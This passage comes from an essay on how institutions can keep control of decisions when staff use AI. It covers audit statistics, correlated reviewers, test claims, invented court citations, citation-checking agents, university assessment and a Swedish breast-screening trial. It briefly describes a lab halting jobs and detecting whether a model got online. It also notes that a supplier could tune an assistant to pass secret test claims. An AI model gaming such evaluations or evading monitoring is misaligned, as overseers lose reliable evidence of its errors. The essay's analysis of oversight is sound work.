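But suppose that 160 of the faulty drafts contain a wrong wage figure, which both reviewers always notice, and 40 overlook a rare exception that neither has heard of. Each reviewer still misses 20 percent. Together they also miss 20 percent, and 40 errors get through, exactly as many as with one reviewer. In general, if each reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then:

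share missed by both = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

When *m* is 20 percent, the result is 4 percent if *ρ* is 0, 12 percent if *ρ* is 0.5, and 20 percent if *ρ* is 1.

The office can influence how often two reviewers miss the same errors. Two caseworkers who read the same AI draft can anchor on the same wrong figure, and the second may also defer to the first one's signature. The office would do better to give the second reviewer the claimant's file without the draft or the first decision, and to choose someone with different training. It also has to watch whether reviewers become less careful because they know someone else will check. If each reviewer began to miss 45 percent of the errors, two independent reviews would together miss about 20 percent, no better than one careful review.

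Working out every claim twice would use up most of the time the assistant saves. The office could limit second reviews to refusals, or to claims involving a rule on which its investigators have recently found mistakes.

### How many claims to audit

A sampled audit can tell the office whether its other measures work. Suppose the office wants a quick check on one type of decision, such as refusals for excess earnings. If a share *p* of these decisions is wrong and investigators examine *n* of them at random, then:

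probability of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 2 percent of items are wrong, an audit of 150 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.98^150) of finding at least one error. An audit of 150 that finds none is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 2 percent.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance that an audit of 150 finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% |
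| 2% | 95% |
| 1% | 78% |
| 0.5% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 14% |

Finding a single error means much less, because the office would probably find one even if only one decision in 200 were wrong. To estimate the error rate, the office needs a larger sample, such as the 480 claims that most American states audit each year.

Audits of this size are also likely to miss rare errors. If one decision in 1,000 wrongly leaves a disabled claimant without any income, the office would have to examine nearly 3,000 decisions to have a 95 percent chance of finding one such error. It would do better to sample heavily from the claims where one could occur.

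The formula assumes that investigators recognise every error they come across. If they recognise only 80 percent, the chance of finding at least one error at a 2 percent error rate falls from 95 to 91 percent. This loss is small if they miss errors at random, but if they always miss the same kind of error, they will not find it however large the sample is.

### Test claims and appeals

When the office plants faulty drafts in the approved assistant, it tests only the people who use that assistant. It can test the whole process by planting a claim instead. Its investigators invent a claimant whose circumstances involve a rare exception, write down the correct decision in advance, and submit the claim like any other. The office then learns whether its process reaches the right answer, whether the caseworker uses the assistant, a chatbot on a phone or neither. Investigators have to intercept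 the decision before any money goes out, and somebody has to play the claimant at the interview, so the office could run only a few such tests.

Real claimants know their own circumstances, so they can discover errors that no investigator would think to look for. A claimant can appeal without knowing whether AI was involved, and need only show that the decision is wrong. If many appeals succeed on the same ground, the office also learns where its process is failing.

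Twelve of the policies in Green's survey give people a right to human intervention after an automated decision. Green considers this a weak protection because people must act after the harm has happened, and many lack the means and knowledge to do so. Rotenberg (2026), who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, likewise writes that individuals cannot realistically carry the burden of finding errors in complex systems. He wants courts, regulators and ombudspersons to share it.

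The benefits office could take on part of that burden. Suppose an outdated limit leads to 100 wrongful refusals and 20 of those claimants win their appeals. If the office corrects only those 20 decisions, 80 people remain without money they are owed. It could instead treat the appeals as evidence of a common fault, search for similar refusals and reopen them all. Appeals will still not uncover wrongful payments, because hardly anyone complains about receiving too much, so only the audit covers both kinds of error.

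### A power to stop that someone has tested

When the office discovers a serious fault, it needs to stop repeating the mistake while it looks for the cause. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), when the company orders one of its own research jobs to halt, the model's output stops within 35 seconds. The company also trains its models without an internet connection and halts the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online.

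OpenAI can do this because it runs the jobs itself. The benefits office could switch off its approved assistant, but not the chatbots on its caseworkers' phones. It can still stop letters from going out. If the case system can hold every refusal based on excess earnings, the faulty ones won't be sent, whichever tool drafted them.

The office should find out how long a halt takes before it needs one. With 10,000 claims a year, it decides about 40 every working day. If the only person who can authorise a halt is on holiday for a week, another 200 decisions go out. The office could run a drill by ordering a halt on an ordinary afternoon and counting the letters that still go out. The drill would also show whether the office can hold refusals without delaying payments, and whether enough caseworkers can decide urgent claims without the assistant.

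The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so a fault that nobody notices can continue for months, even if the office could have stopped it quickly.

### A standard that does not come from the AI

All these measures depend on someone who can identify the right answer without taking it from the AI. The case system needs an official list of the regulations in force. Investigators have to work out claims from the evidence, and whoever writes a test claim has to know the correct decision. An appeal needs a tribunal that can reach its own conclusion, and a manager who halts refusals needs grounds for thinking they are wrong.

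If the investigators start using the same assistant as the caseworkers, with the same outdated earnings limit, they will confirm every wrongful refusal based on that limit. The office's measured error rate will fall while its real error rate stays the same. A larger audit would make the office more confident in the measured rate without correcting it.

Most benefit claims can be checked against an independent standard, and in medicine a later biopsy or the course of the illness may provide one. Original essays and novel legal cases may have no such standard. A university could have two examiners mark a sample of essays without seeing the AI's grade or each other's. Their agreement would show that they mark consistently, but both could overlook the same quality in an essay, so the university would still depend on selecting and training them well.

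Where an independent standard exists, premise 5 is false as a claim about errors. The office can measure how often its decisions are wrong, and change the process that produces them, while knowing little about how each caseworker works. But even when the error rate is low, claimants get a decision from someone who understood their case only if the caseworker has the time and ability to read the file.

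## Have institutions kept control where they tried?

An independent standard makes it possible to measure errors, but somebody has to apply it and act on the result. Courts, universities and breast-screening clinics have tried to keep control of their work while people use AI for parts of it. Lawyers and litigants have been citing invented cases since at least 2023, even though the courts' problem looks the easiest of the three. Anyone with a good legal database can find out within seconds whether a case exists.

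### When guidance was not enough

Frederick Ayinde took the London borough of Haringey to court because it had not housed him while it reviewed a decision on his housing application. His barrister's written argument relied on a High Court case called *El Gendi*, which does not exist. Its reference number belonged to a judgment about a charity's business rates. The barrister also wrote that the Housing Act requires councils to house people during such a review, when the Act only allows them to.

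In another case, a solicitor relied on his client's legal research without checking it. One of the invented decisions, which his side cited to Mrs Justice Dias, was attributed to her.

In the High Court of Justice's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two senior judges found "no shortage of professional guidance" on the risks of using AI for legal research. The barristers' and solicitors' professional bodies had published warnings from 2023 onwards. The judges concluded that guidance alone was insufficient. They called for "practical and effective measures" from regulators and from the people who run legal practices, such as managing partners of law firms and heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers work). In future cases of this kind, the court would ask whether those leaders had met their responsibilities.

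The judgment made leaders answerable for how their colleagues work, a step from individual towards institutional control. But the judges did not specify which measures to take, so a firm could respond with more training and another reminder.

In February 2025, the barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three British cases involving AI hallucinations or fake citations. By October 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100, some only suspected. About 64 percent involve people or companies without a lawyer, so no managing partner supervises them. Only 18 percent clearly involve lawyers or their firms.

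Leaders may also find it hard to say what counts as using AI. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a passage saying the newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A prosecution service could ban chatbots and still have staff who read such answers at the top of their search results.

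### A law firm with tracked training

Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street law firm, had already done much of what a court might expect of managing partners. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* describes the firm's rules. Lawyers could use generative AI only after completing two training modules, and the firm tracked and verified completion. In the training, the firm warned them about invented cases and told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Failing to verify AI output violated firm policy.

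Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reports that on 18 April 2026 the firm apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained AI hallucinations. The motion included fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities. A second check inside the firm also missed them. The firm learned of the errors from Boies Schiller Flexner, a law firm on the other side of the case.

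Sullivan & Cromwell could prove that its lawyers had finished their training, but it had no comparable proof that anyone had looked up the citations in this motion. A filing system that holds back a document until someone has opened every cited case could have provided that proof, and it would make even a lawyer in a hurry open the cases.

Boies Schiller was not necessarily more careful. Earlier in 2026 its own lawyers had apologised for invented material in a case against Amazon. A lawyer at another firm had produced the material with AI, and they had failed to catch it. But an opponent gains from finding a mistake and had no part in writing the document. A colleague who reads a draft late at night, expecting it to be sound, has neither advantage and may overlook the same things as the author.

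This is one motion from a firm that files many. The firm's rules may have prevented other invented citations that nobody outside would hear about. But they did not stop these invented cases from reaching the court, and it was the opposing side that found them.

### What 2,334 cases can prove

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Earlier counts show how fast it grew:

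| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content, plus some where AI use was only alleged. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it leaves out the larger number of fake citations that no court has written about. Not every entry records a punishment. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026. Only 116 of these recorded a professional sanction, and where money had to be paid, the median amount was $3,000.

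It is tempting to conclude that sanctions have failed, since courts have punished people since 2023 and the number of cases has soared. But the count depends on three things:

cases = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share that a court notices and writes about

Suppose that lawyers and litigants file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in a year, 1 percent of them contain an invented case, and judges discuss 10 percent of those in writing. The database gains 100 entries. The next year there are 300,000 such documents. Fear of sanctions has reduced the share with an invented case to 0.5 percent, but judges now know what to look for and discuss 20 percent of those in writing. The database gains 300 entries, three times as many as the year before, even though each document is half as likely to contain an invented case.

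AI use has grown. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that, in one American survey, the share of summer associates (law students working at firms) who used AI at work rose from 80 to 96 percent in a year.

It is harder to tell whether detection improved. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) objects that if people had merely become better at finding cases, they would also have found many from 2023 and 2024. The objection is weak because the database records decisions rather than filings, and a judge who failed to notice an invented case in 2023 left no decision for anyone to find later.

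The newest quarterly case counts, however, are falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks hallucinations are not a major problem. If Charlotin is right, the fall is also weak evidence about the effect of sanctions.

Some of the fall may also disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, so the other 944 cases must date from before 2026. But the database held only 690 cases in mid-December 2025. Unless courts issued about 250 decisions in the last two weeks of that year, Charlotin found many of the pre-2026 cases months later, and will probably find more from the summer of 2026.

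Better models could plausibly explain the fall in 2026, but progress has not been steady. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight successive versions of free ChatGPT to draft the same 92 legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 citations. Early versions invented or mismatched around a quarter of them. The rate fell to 1.23 percent with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The experiment ended with a model from November 2025, so it cannot show whether later models caused the fall.

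To find out whether sanctions work, researchers would need to draw a random sample of all filings, look up every citation, and compare courts that punish harshly with similar courts that do not. Nobody could do that from a list of only the cases that were discovered.

### Making the signer responsible

Since June 2026, court rules in two large American states have required the person who files a document to check it. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) covers civil and criminal cases in all of that system's courts. Attorneys may use AI without disclosing it, but they must "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated material, according to the court system's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026). A model rule in the appendix, quoted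 by LexBlog (2026), also addresses parties without an attorney.

Under Florida's rule, anyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule does not mention AI. Judges can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissing the case. Several local courts had required people to disclose their use of AI. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) forbids such requirements because the duties had come to vary from court to court.

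Both states have stopped trying to find out who uses AI. In Florida, the signer is responsible for an invented case whether it came from a chatbot, another person or faulty memory, so a judge who finds one doesn't need to prove that AI was used. This makes the rule much easier to enforce than a duty to disclose.

It is still an instruction, and a lawyer can sign without checking. Sullivan & Cromwell already had a stricter rule for its lawyers. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for AI but did not adopt it, while the Ninth Circuit imposed two years of certification on a single firm it had sanctioned, according to Vaquill. The New York and Florida rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effects.

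The rules are also hardest to follow for people who represent themselves, who account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted. Many don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, and they rarely have access to the commercial databases that lawyers use to look cases up. Florida can penalise them for an invented citation, but its new rule does not give them a way to detect one.

### Linked citations and copies of cases

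Courts could instead change what a filing has to contain. One proposal would require each citation to link to the case in an official database. A link to the reference number given for *El Gendi* would have opened a judgment about business rates, and a clerk with no knowledge of housing law could have seen that the names did not match.

A court could also require copies of the cases that parties cite. In 2023 an English tax tribunal compared the two sides' papers, as the High Court recounts in an appendix to Ayinde. The tax authority had supplied the full text of every judgment it relied on, while the taxpayer, Mrs Harber, had supplied only summaries of nine decisions, none of which was genuine. She had not heard of the free websites where she could have checked for them.

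But attachments can be fabricated too. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made fabricated citations widely known in 2023, the judge ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions they had cited. They filed apparent excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. A link to a database that the filer does not control is harder to fake.

Links work only if the cases are freely available. England has the National Archives' database, and Canada has CanLII, a free national service. One Canadian tribunal remarked that checking an AI's citation takes only "a simple search on CanLII". The United States has no complete equivalent. Its largest free collections lack some genuine decisions and many official page numbers, so an American court that insisted on links to free sources would reject some correct citations or force people to pay for a subscription.

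### Automatic checks at the courthouse door

Software could look up every citation when a document arrives at a court. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson propose that courts screen filings then or earlier, so that clerks spend less time chasing invented cases and more time helping people without a lawyer.

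To find out how well this might work, they took excerpts from 245 appellate briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in some of them, and added 300 short case summaries written by language models. They then gave the material to AI agents that could search legal databases and the web. The table shows how many errors of each kind an agent based on GPT-5 caught in the first version of the study. The last two rows list mistakes that Hicks describes but the Princeton test did not include.

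| Error | Caught by the agent | What else can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | A database lookup |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 97.1% | A database lookup |
| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% | A search of the judgment's text |
| The case does not support the point | 84.0% | A careful reading |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% | A database with official page numbers |
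| A later court has overturned the case | Not tested | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case |
| The argument harms the client | Not tested | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

The agent did worst on page numbers mainly, but not only, because free databases often leave them out. *Is this Citation on Point?* tested 14 models on citations to the right case but the wrong page, and found that they tended to accept any citation to a case on the right topic. Even GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort missed 40 percent of the wrong page references in court opinions and 18 percent in briefs.

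False alarms are a bigger obstacle for a court. In a later version of the Princeton study, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), the GPT-5 agent found 84.4 percent of the planted errors, but only 40.8 percent of its warnings were correct. Claude Code, running the newer model Opus 4.8, found only 62.8 percent of the errors, but 76.1 percent of its warnings were correct.

These figures make both systems look more reliable than they would be on material with fewer errors, because about a quarter of the citations in the test material were faulty. If only about 3 percent were faulty and the systems performed the same otherwise, roughly 23 percent of Claude Code's warnings would be correct, and 6 percent of GPT-5's. A clerk who received 16 warnings from the GPT-5 agent would find about one real error, and might soon stop checking the warnings.

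Some of the false alarms come from gaps in the databases. The test included 132 genuine citations that the free service CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash about two thirds. A court with a commercial subscription would run into fewer gaps, and current models are stronger than the ones in the test. The agents also found more than ten real mistakes by lawyers in the original briefs.

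A court could avoid most of the problem by automating less. Software would check only whether each cited case exists and has the right name, since the agent caught nearly all errors of those two kinds. If the software could not find a case, it would request a link or an official copy from the filer before accepting the document. A filer citing a real but obscure case would lose a few minutes, and nobody would be accused because a database was incomplete.

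Such a check would prevent most of the embarrassing stories about invented cases, but it would not make legal arguments good. It would have prevented *El Gendi* but missed the barrister's mistake about the Housing Act. Hicks cites a test in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly or relied on decisions that had been set aside. Briefs with these errors cite real cases and read like ordinary legal writing, so a judge may be more likely to believe them than a brief with an obvious fake.

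### Universities retreat to the examination room

A university cannot look up whether a student wrote an essay. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted GPT-4's answers to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading under the names of invented students. The markers, who did not know about the test, failed to flag 94 percent of the AI's submissions and on average gave the AI's work higher grades than real students' work.

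Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, has advised universities to stop relying on detection. *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025) treats detecting AI use with certainty in unsupervised work as practically impossible. The regulator wants universities to redesign assessment so that they can still vouch for what their graduates know. They can place secure assessments at a few important points in a degree, include at least one in every subject, or combine the two.

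The University of Sydney divides its assessments into two "lanes". In the secure lane, the university decides which tools students may use and supervises their work, for example in a written exam, a practical test or a conversation with an examiner. In the open lane, students may use AI, and the university does not try to enforce limits on how they use it. Teachers are supposed to help students use AI well.

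Sydney's design gives up control of AI use in open assignments to keep control of the degree through secure assessments. A student may let AI write every open assignment but still has to pass the secure assessments. For this to work, the secure assessments must cover everything the degree is supposed to certify, and a student who fails them must not be able to make up the marks with open work.

Supervising assessments takes much more staff time than adding a sentence to a course handbook. If an examiner spends 20 minutes with each of 300 students, the conversations alone take 100 hours. A degree with 24 subjects would need 2,400 hours per year group if every subject used these conversations, but 600 if the university chose six. Carrigan doubts that universities have enough teachers for large classes, and these figures make that doubt a good reason to plan security across a whole degree. However,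 a student who has learned little may not find out until one of those six assessments, perhaps a year or more after starting to fall behind.

Supervision shows who did the work, but not whether the assessment measures the right thing. A two-hour exam cannot show whether someone can research a question for a month and revise an argument three times. An oral exam may favour people who are quick and confident. *Oral versus written assessments* (2012) provides some reassuring evidence. Huxham, Campbell and Westwood randomly assigned 99 biology students to answer the same questions in speech or in writing. The students who spoke did better, and no group seemed to be at a disadvantage. But because the results differed, a university that switches from written to oral exams cannot compare the new marks directly with the old ones.

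Universities have good reason to believe that secure assessments restore control over who earned the mark. They have much less evidence about how the two-lane system affects learning, and none of the evidence above shows that students learn more under it. To find out, a university could give a supervised test to similar students before and after the reform, or introduce the reform in some courses earlier than in others.

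### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that an institution can keep control while AI does part of the work comes from breast screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images, as is standard in Europe. In the AI group, a system first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and in the riskier cases the system marked suspicious areas on the images.

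Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. Gommers and colleagues (2026) followed with the trial's main result, in *The Lancet*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
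| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The clinics found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened while the radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. False alarms hardly increased.

Screening can pick up some cancers that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not necessarily an improvement. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as the main measure. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening, often because the woman has noticed a symptom. Some have grown since the screening, and others were visible on the images but missed by the readers. If the AI had led radiologists to overlook dangerous cancers, the number of interval cancers should have gone up.

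The rate of cancers found between screenings was 12 percent lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. But the researchers had decided before the trial to accept the AI-supported process if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and they could. Screening detected 80.5 percent of all the cancers found at or between screenings in the group screened with AI, compared with 73.8 percent in the group screened without it.

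MASAI tested the whole process, so it did not need to measure how carefully any radiologist looked. Some of them may well have deferred to the AI, as radiologists did in the earlier mammogram experiment when researchers deliberately gave them wrong suggestions. If so, the harm was too small to outweigh the benefits, at least with this system and the errors it naturally made. Inspecting the radiologists' habits or having them sign each report could not have established that.

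The trial tested one AI system in one country over one round of screening. It can't show whether radiologists will lose skill over ten years of reading this way, or whether the additional cancers found will save lives. A clinic that buys a different system, or updates the same one, would have to measure again. Waiting for interval cancers takes about two years, so a clinic also needs faster warning signs, such as a sudden change in how many women it recalls.

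### Why some checks worked

Control was easier in these cases because there was a right answer that did not come from the AI, it was easy to find out, and all the work passed through a single point where the institution could check it.

| | Invented citations | Student essays | Breast screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a right answer? | Yes | Often not | Yes, but it may take two years |
| What does a check cost? | Seconds, with a good database | Hours of supervision | Years of follow-up |
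| Where can the institution check? | When someone files a document | In a supervised assessment | In the screening programme |
| Who does the checking? | Mostly opponents and judges | Examiners | Researchers and clinics |

Courts meet all three conditions and have had the most public failures, while the Swedish clinics succeeded even though finding out the right answer was slow and expensive. The conditions make control possible, but an institution still has to check the work. Most courts leave that to the people who file documents, and discover missed errors only if an opponent or a judge happens to look. In MASAI, the Swedish trial, the researchers decided before the first examination what they would measure and how bad a result they would accept.

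Invented references can go undetected when nobody has a strong reason to check them, as scientific publishing shows. Scientific references are about as easy to look up as legal ones, and every paper passes through a journal or an online archive. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 were invented in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Authors have no opponent who would gain by exposing a false reference, and reviewers, who are usually unpaid, seldom look up every source.

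A benefits office meets the same three conditions as a court for most of its decisions. But hardly any claimants have a law firm to check the refusal letter line by line, so the office would have to do that itself before sending it.

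## What could defeat institutional control?

The staff who check a benefits office's refusal letters before they are sent may use AI as routinely as the caseworkers do. This is one of several reasons to doubt that an institution can keep control once individuals have lost it. Some of these objections might be impossible to answer with any amount of money or staff. Others show only that control takes more of both than its supporters admit.

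### When the checkers use AI too

Institutions consist of individuals. If caseworkers rely on chatbots, the investigators who audit their decisions, the managers who read the audits and the judges who hear the appeals may rely on them too. Every checker then needs another checker, a problem philosophers call a regress.

More than 60 percent of the American federal judges who answered a December 2025 survey had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*). The survey was emailed to a random sample of 502 judges, and 112 replied. Most of their AI use was for tasks such as legal research, and only two judges said they used AI to make decisions. Those who replied may not be typical, and AI use in the courts has probably grown in the year since the survey.

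Some judges also don't know whether their staff use AI, according to a survey by Jaitley and colleagues. One judge used no AI tools but received research findings from a spouse who did. Fifteen judges reported using at least one of the tools on the survey's list, three of them weekly, but then said they did not use AI in their work. About a quarter of the judges surveyed had no official policy on AI use by their staff.

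The evidence on senior managers is weaker. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) describes a survey by Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software. The survey found that 69 percent of top executives put speed before security when using AI, compared with 37 percent of frontline staff. Teramind also reported that the leaders who set AI policy were the most likely to bypass it. But it says it surveyed 300 security leaders, so it is unclear where the figure for frontline staff came from. In a separate survey by BlackFog, another security company, 69 percent of presidents and top executives were comfortable with staff using unapproved AI. Neither 69 percent figure measures how often leaders use unapproved tools themselves. In the public sector, at least, supervisors used generative AI more than their staff did, so there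 is little reason to think that managers don't use AI.

The regress stops at a check whose result doesn't depend on whether the checker uses AI. One judge in the survey described a law clerk who wrote a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI to write its own version. Ten of the 11 cases the AI cited were fake. A legal database would have no record of those ten cases, however much a clerk used AI. Similarly, staff in a benefits office can check against an employer's wage records, which don't change when the staff use AI.

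A checker who gains from finding mistakes can also prevent institutional control from failing. Boies Schiller exposed Sullivan & Cromwell's invented citations because it stood to gain from finding them, though it had earlier apologised for invented citations of its own.

Not every checker has to avoid AI. Suppose 2 percent of the benefits office's decisions are wrong, half of them because of faults in the assistant. If investigators use the same assistant for 40 percent of the claims they audit, and repeat its mistakes on those claims, they will report an error rate of 1.6 percent, which is too low but would still rise if the assistant got worse. If they used it for every claim, they would report 1 percent however bad the assistant became. The office could find out how close it is to that point by giving its investigators some old claims whose correct answers it settled before it bought the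 assistant.

The regress is much harder to stop where expert judgement is the only standard. If every examiner in a department asks the same chatbot what mark an essay deserves, adding a third or fourth examiner makes the mark look more reliable without making it so. The department would need some examiners who still mark without AI, and would have to supervise them to make sure they do. Control becomes impossible only if no such people are left, so while some remain, the regress objection is a reason to pay to keep them.

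### Depending on the supplier to judge the product

The company that sells the office its assistant knows far more about the assistant than the office does. It knows what data it trained the model on, which faults its tests found and what it changed in the last update. A regulator or employer that relies on the company for all of this information can hardly judge the assistant independently.

The supplier may also make policy without anyone noticing. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, object that AI systems leave moral choices to their developers. They credit a colleague with the related idea that AI moves decisions from experts in fields such as health care to experts in coding. In the benefits office, a programmer might decide that the assistant should draft a refusal when a payslip is missing, instead of asking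 the claimant for it. The programmer would be deciding who bears the risk of lost paperwork, and the office's director might never hear of it.

American judges seem to choose AI tools partly by the supplier's name. They used products built into established legal research services more than general chatbots, and Jaitley and colleagues take this as a sign that familiarity and perceived reliability may strongly influence the choice. Around 61 percent of the judges said that their court administration had offered no AI training or that they weren't sure whether it had. A well-known name is a reasonable guide, because legal research companies can connect their AI to real cases, which reduces the risk of fake ones, but preventing the AI from misdescribing what a real case decided is harder.

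An office can measure how often an AI assistant is wrong without knowing how it works. Nevada's contract leaves that judgement to state workers, not Google.

An office that checks only finished claims would be slow to notice a bad update. Suppose a new version of the assistant raises the share of faulty drafts from 2 to 6 percent. Investigators who examine 40 claims a month would find about one faulty draft a month before the update and two or three afterwards, so they could need several months to be sure of the change. The office could detect it in an afternoon by running each new version on 500 old claims with known answers, where the number of faulty drafts would rise from about 10 to about 30. It has to keep those claims secret from the supplier, which could otherwise tune the assistant to pass.

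Institutions have also reduced their dependence on suppliers before. Hartzog and Silbey recount that legal database companies offered law schools cheap access in exchange for training students on the companies' products. Some schools responded by building free public databases of law, including Cornell's Legal Information Institute, and helping others do the same. Anyone can now use those databases to look up a suspicious citation.

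Dependence on suppliers therefore makes control more expensive, especially for a small office that would have to build its own set of test claims. Several offices that apply the same law could share a set. But old claims won't reveal a fault that appears only in untested circumstances. The office needs the supplier's knowledge of such faults, and the best it can do is write a duty to disclose them into the contract.

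### Who would pay for the checks?

Suppose the assistant saves the benefits office half an hour on each of its 10,000 claims, or 5,000 hours a year. The office then decides to do everything properly:

| Use of staff time | Hours per year |
|---|---|
| Saved by the assistant | 5,000 |
| Reading each draft for 20 minutes instead of six | −2,333 |
| Auditing 480 claims at three hours each | −1,440 |
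| Practice without AI | −500 |
| Test drafts with planted errors | −80 |
| Left over | 647 |

A neighbouring office that skips all these checks keeps the full 5,000 hours. It also reports no errors, because it has no audit to find them. On paper it is cheaper and more accurate, so a finance ministry might ask the careful office why it can't do as well.

Hartzog and Silbey expect financial pressure to push institutions to replace people with AI as soon as it seems good enough. They cite a projection from the Wharton business school that average labour cost savings from AI will grow from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. The more speculative *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that if AI becomes able to do most human intellectual work, institutions will treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. It predicts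 that people will then lose the ability to judge, and therefore to object.

These are predictions, and Teramind's figures on speed and security measure attitudes, so neither shows how many organisations have cut their checks after adopting AI. The advisers in Polish job centres were as overworked as the imaginary caseworker, but one example does not show how common the problem is.

Careless AI use can also cost an employer money. According to an IBM report cited by Human Resources Director, high levels of shadow AI added an average of $670,000 to the cost of a data breach. This risk gives employers a reason to control where their data goes. But an office has little financial reason to look for wrongful refusals, because the claimant bears most of the loss and the office may even save money if the claimant doesn't appeal.

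A careful office can escape this competition if its neighbours have to run the same checks. The federal quota for auditing American unemployment claims does this, because no state can look better by auditing less. The Swedish breast-screening trial is also encouraging, since its clinics saved staff time without reducing safety.

The incentive objection suggests that institutions will often fail to pay for control voluntarily, and that the rules on checking have to come from someone who does not benefit from skipping it. Like the earlier objections, it doesn't show that control is impossible.

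### Does AI wear institutions out?

Hartzog and Silbey go further than any of these objections. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, higher education and a free press. In their terms, a hospital is an organisation, while medicine is an institution, made up of the shared norms and values by which people in a hospital understand what they are there to do. If AI weakens those norms, a hospital could keep its audits and its power to stop a process but lose the people who would use them well.

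Their argument has three main premises:

- **Expertise.** When AI is right, people practise less and pass on less knowledge to their successors. When it is wrong, they have to spend time finding and repairing its mistakes. The institution loses in both cases.
- **Decision-making.** AI turns rules that people could discuss and challenge into settings inside a machine. It also removes people who might refuse to go along. The example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an American missile launch that his warning system had wrongly detected.
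- **Human ties.** People who turn to AI instead of to colleagues have fewer chances to argue, learn from one another and develop a shared purpose.

The first premise is well supported for people who learn a job while AI does most of the work, but unproven for people who already know the job. The claim that the institution loses even when AI is right also assumes that the institution still needs the skills people stop practising.

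The second premise depends on how an organisation uses AI. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a tax office that demands $100,000 from someone and cannot explain how its AI system reached the figure. That would be objectionable, but if the office used AI only to choose which tax returns to examine, and an official then worked out the debt from the taxpayer's records, the office could give its reasons in full. The Petrov example is a good one, but an institution can also discourage human dissent without help from AI, as some Polish managers did when they prohibited advisers from overriding the algorithm.

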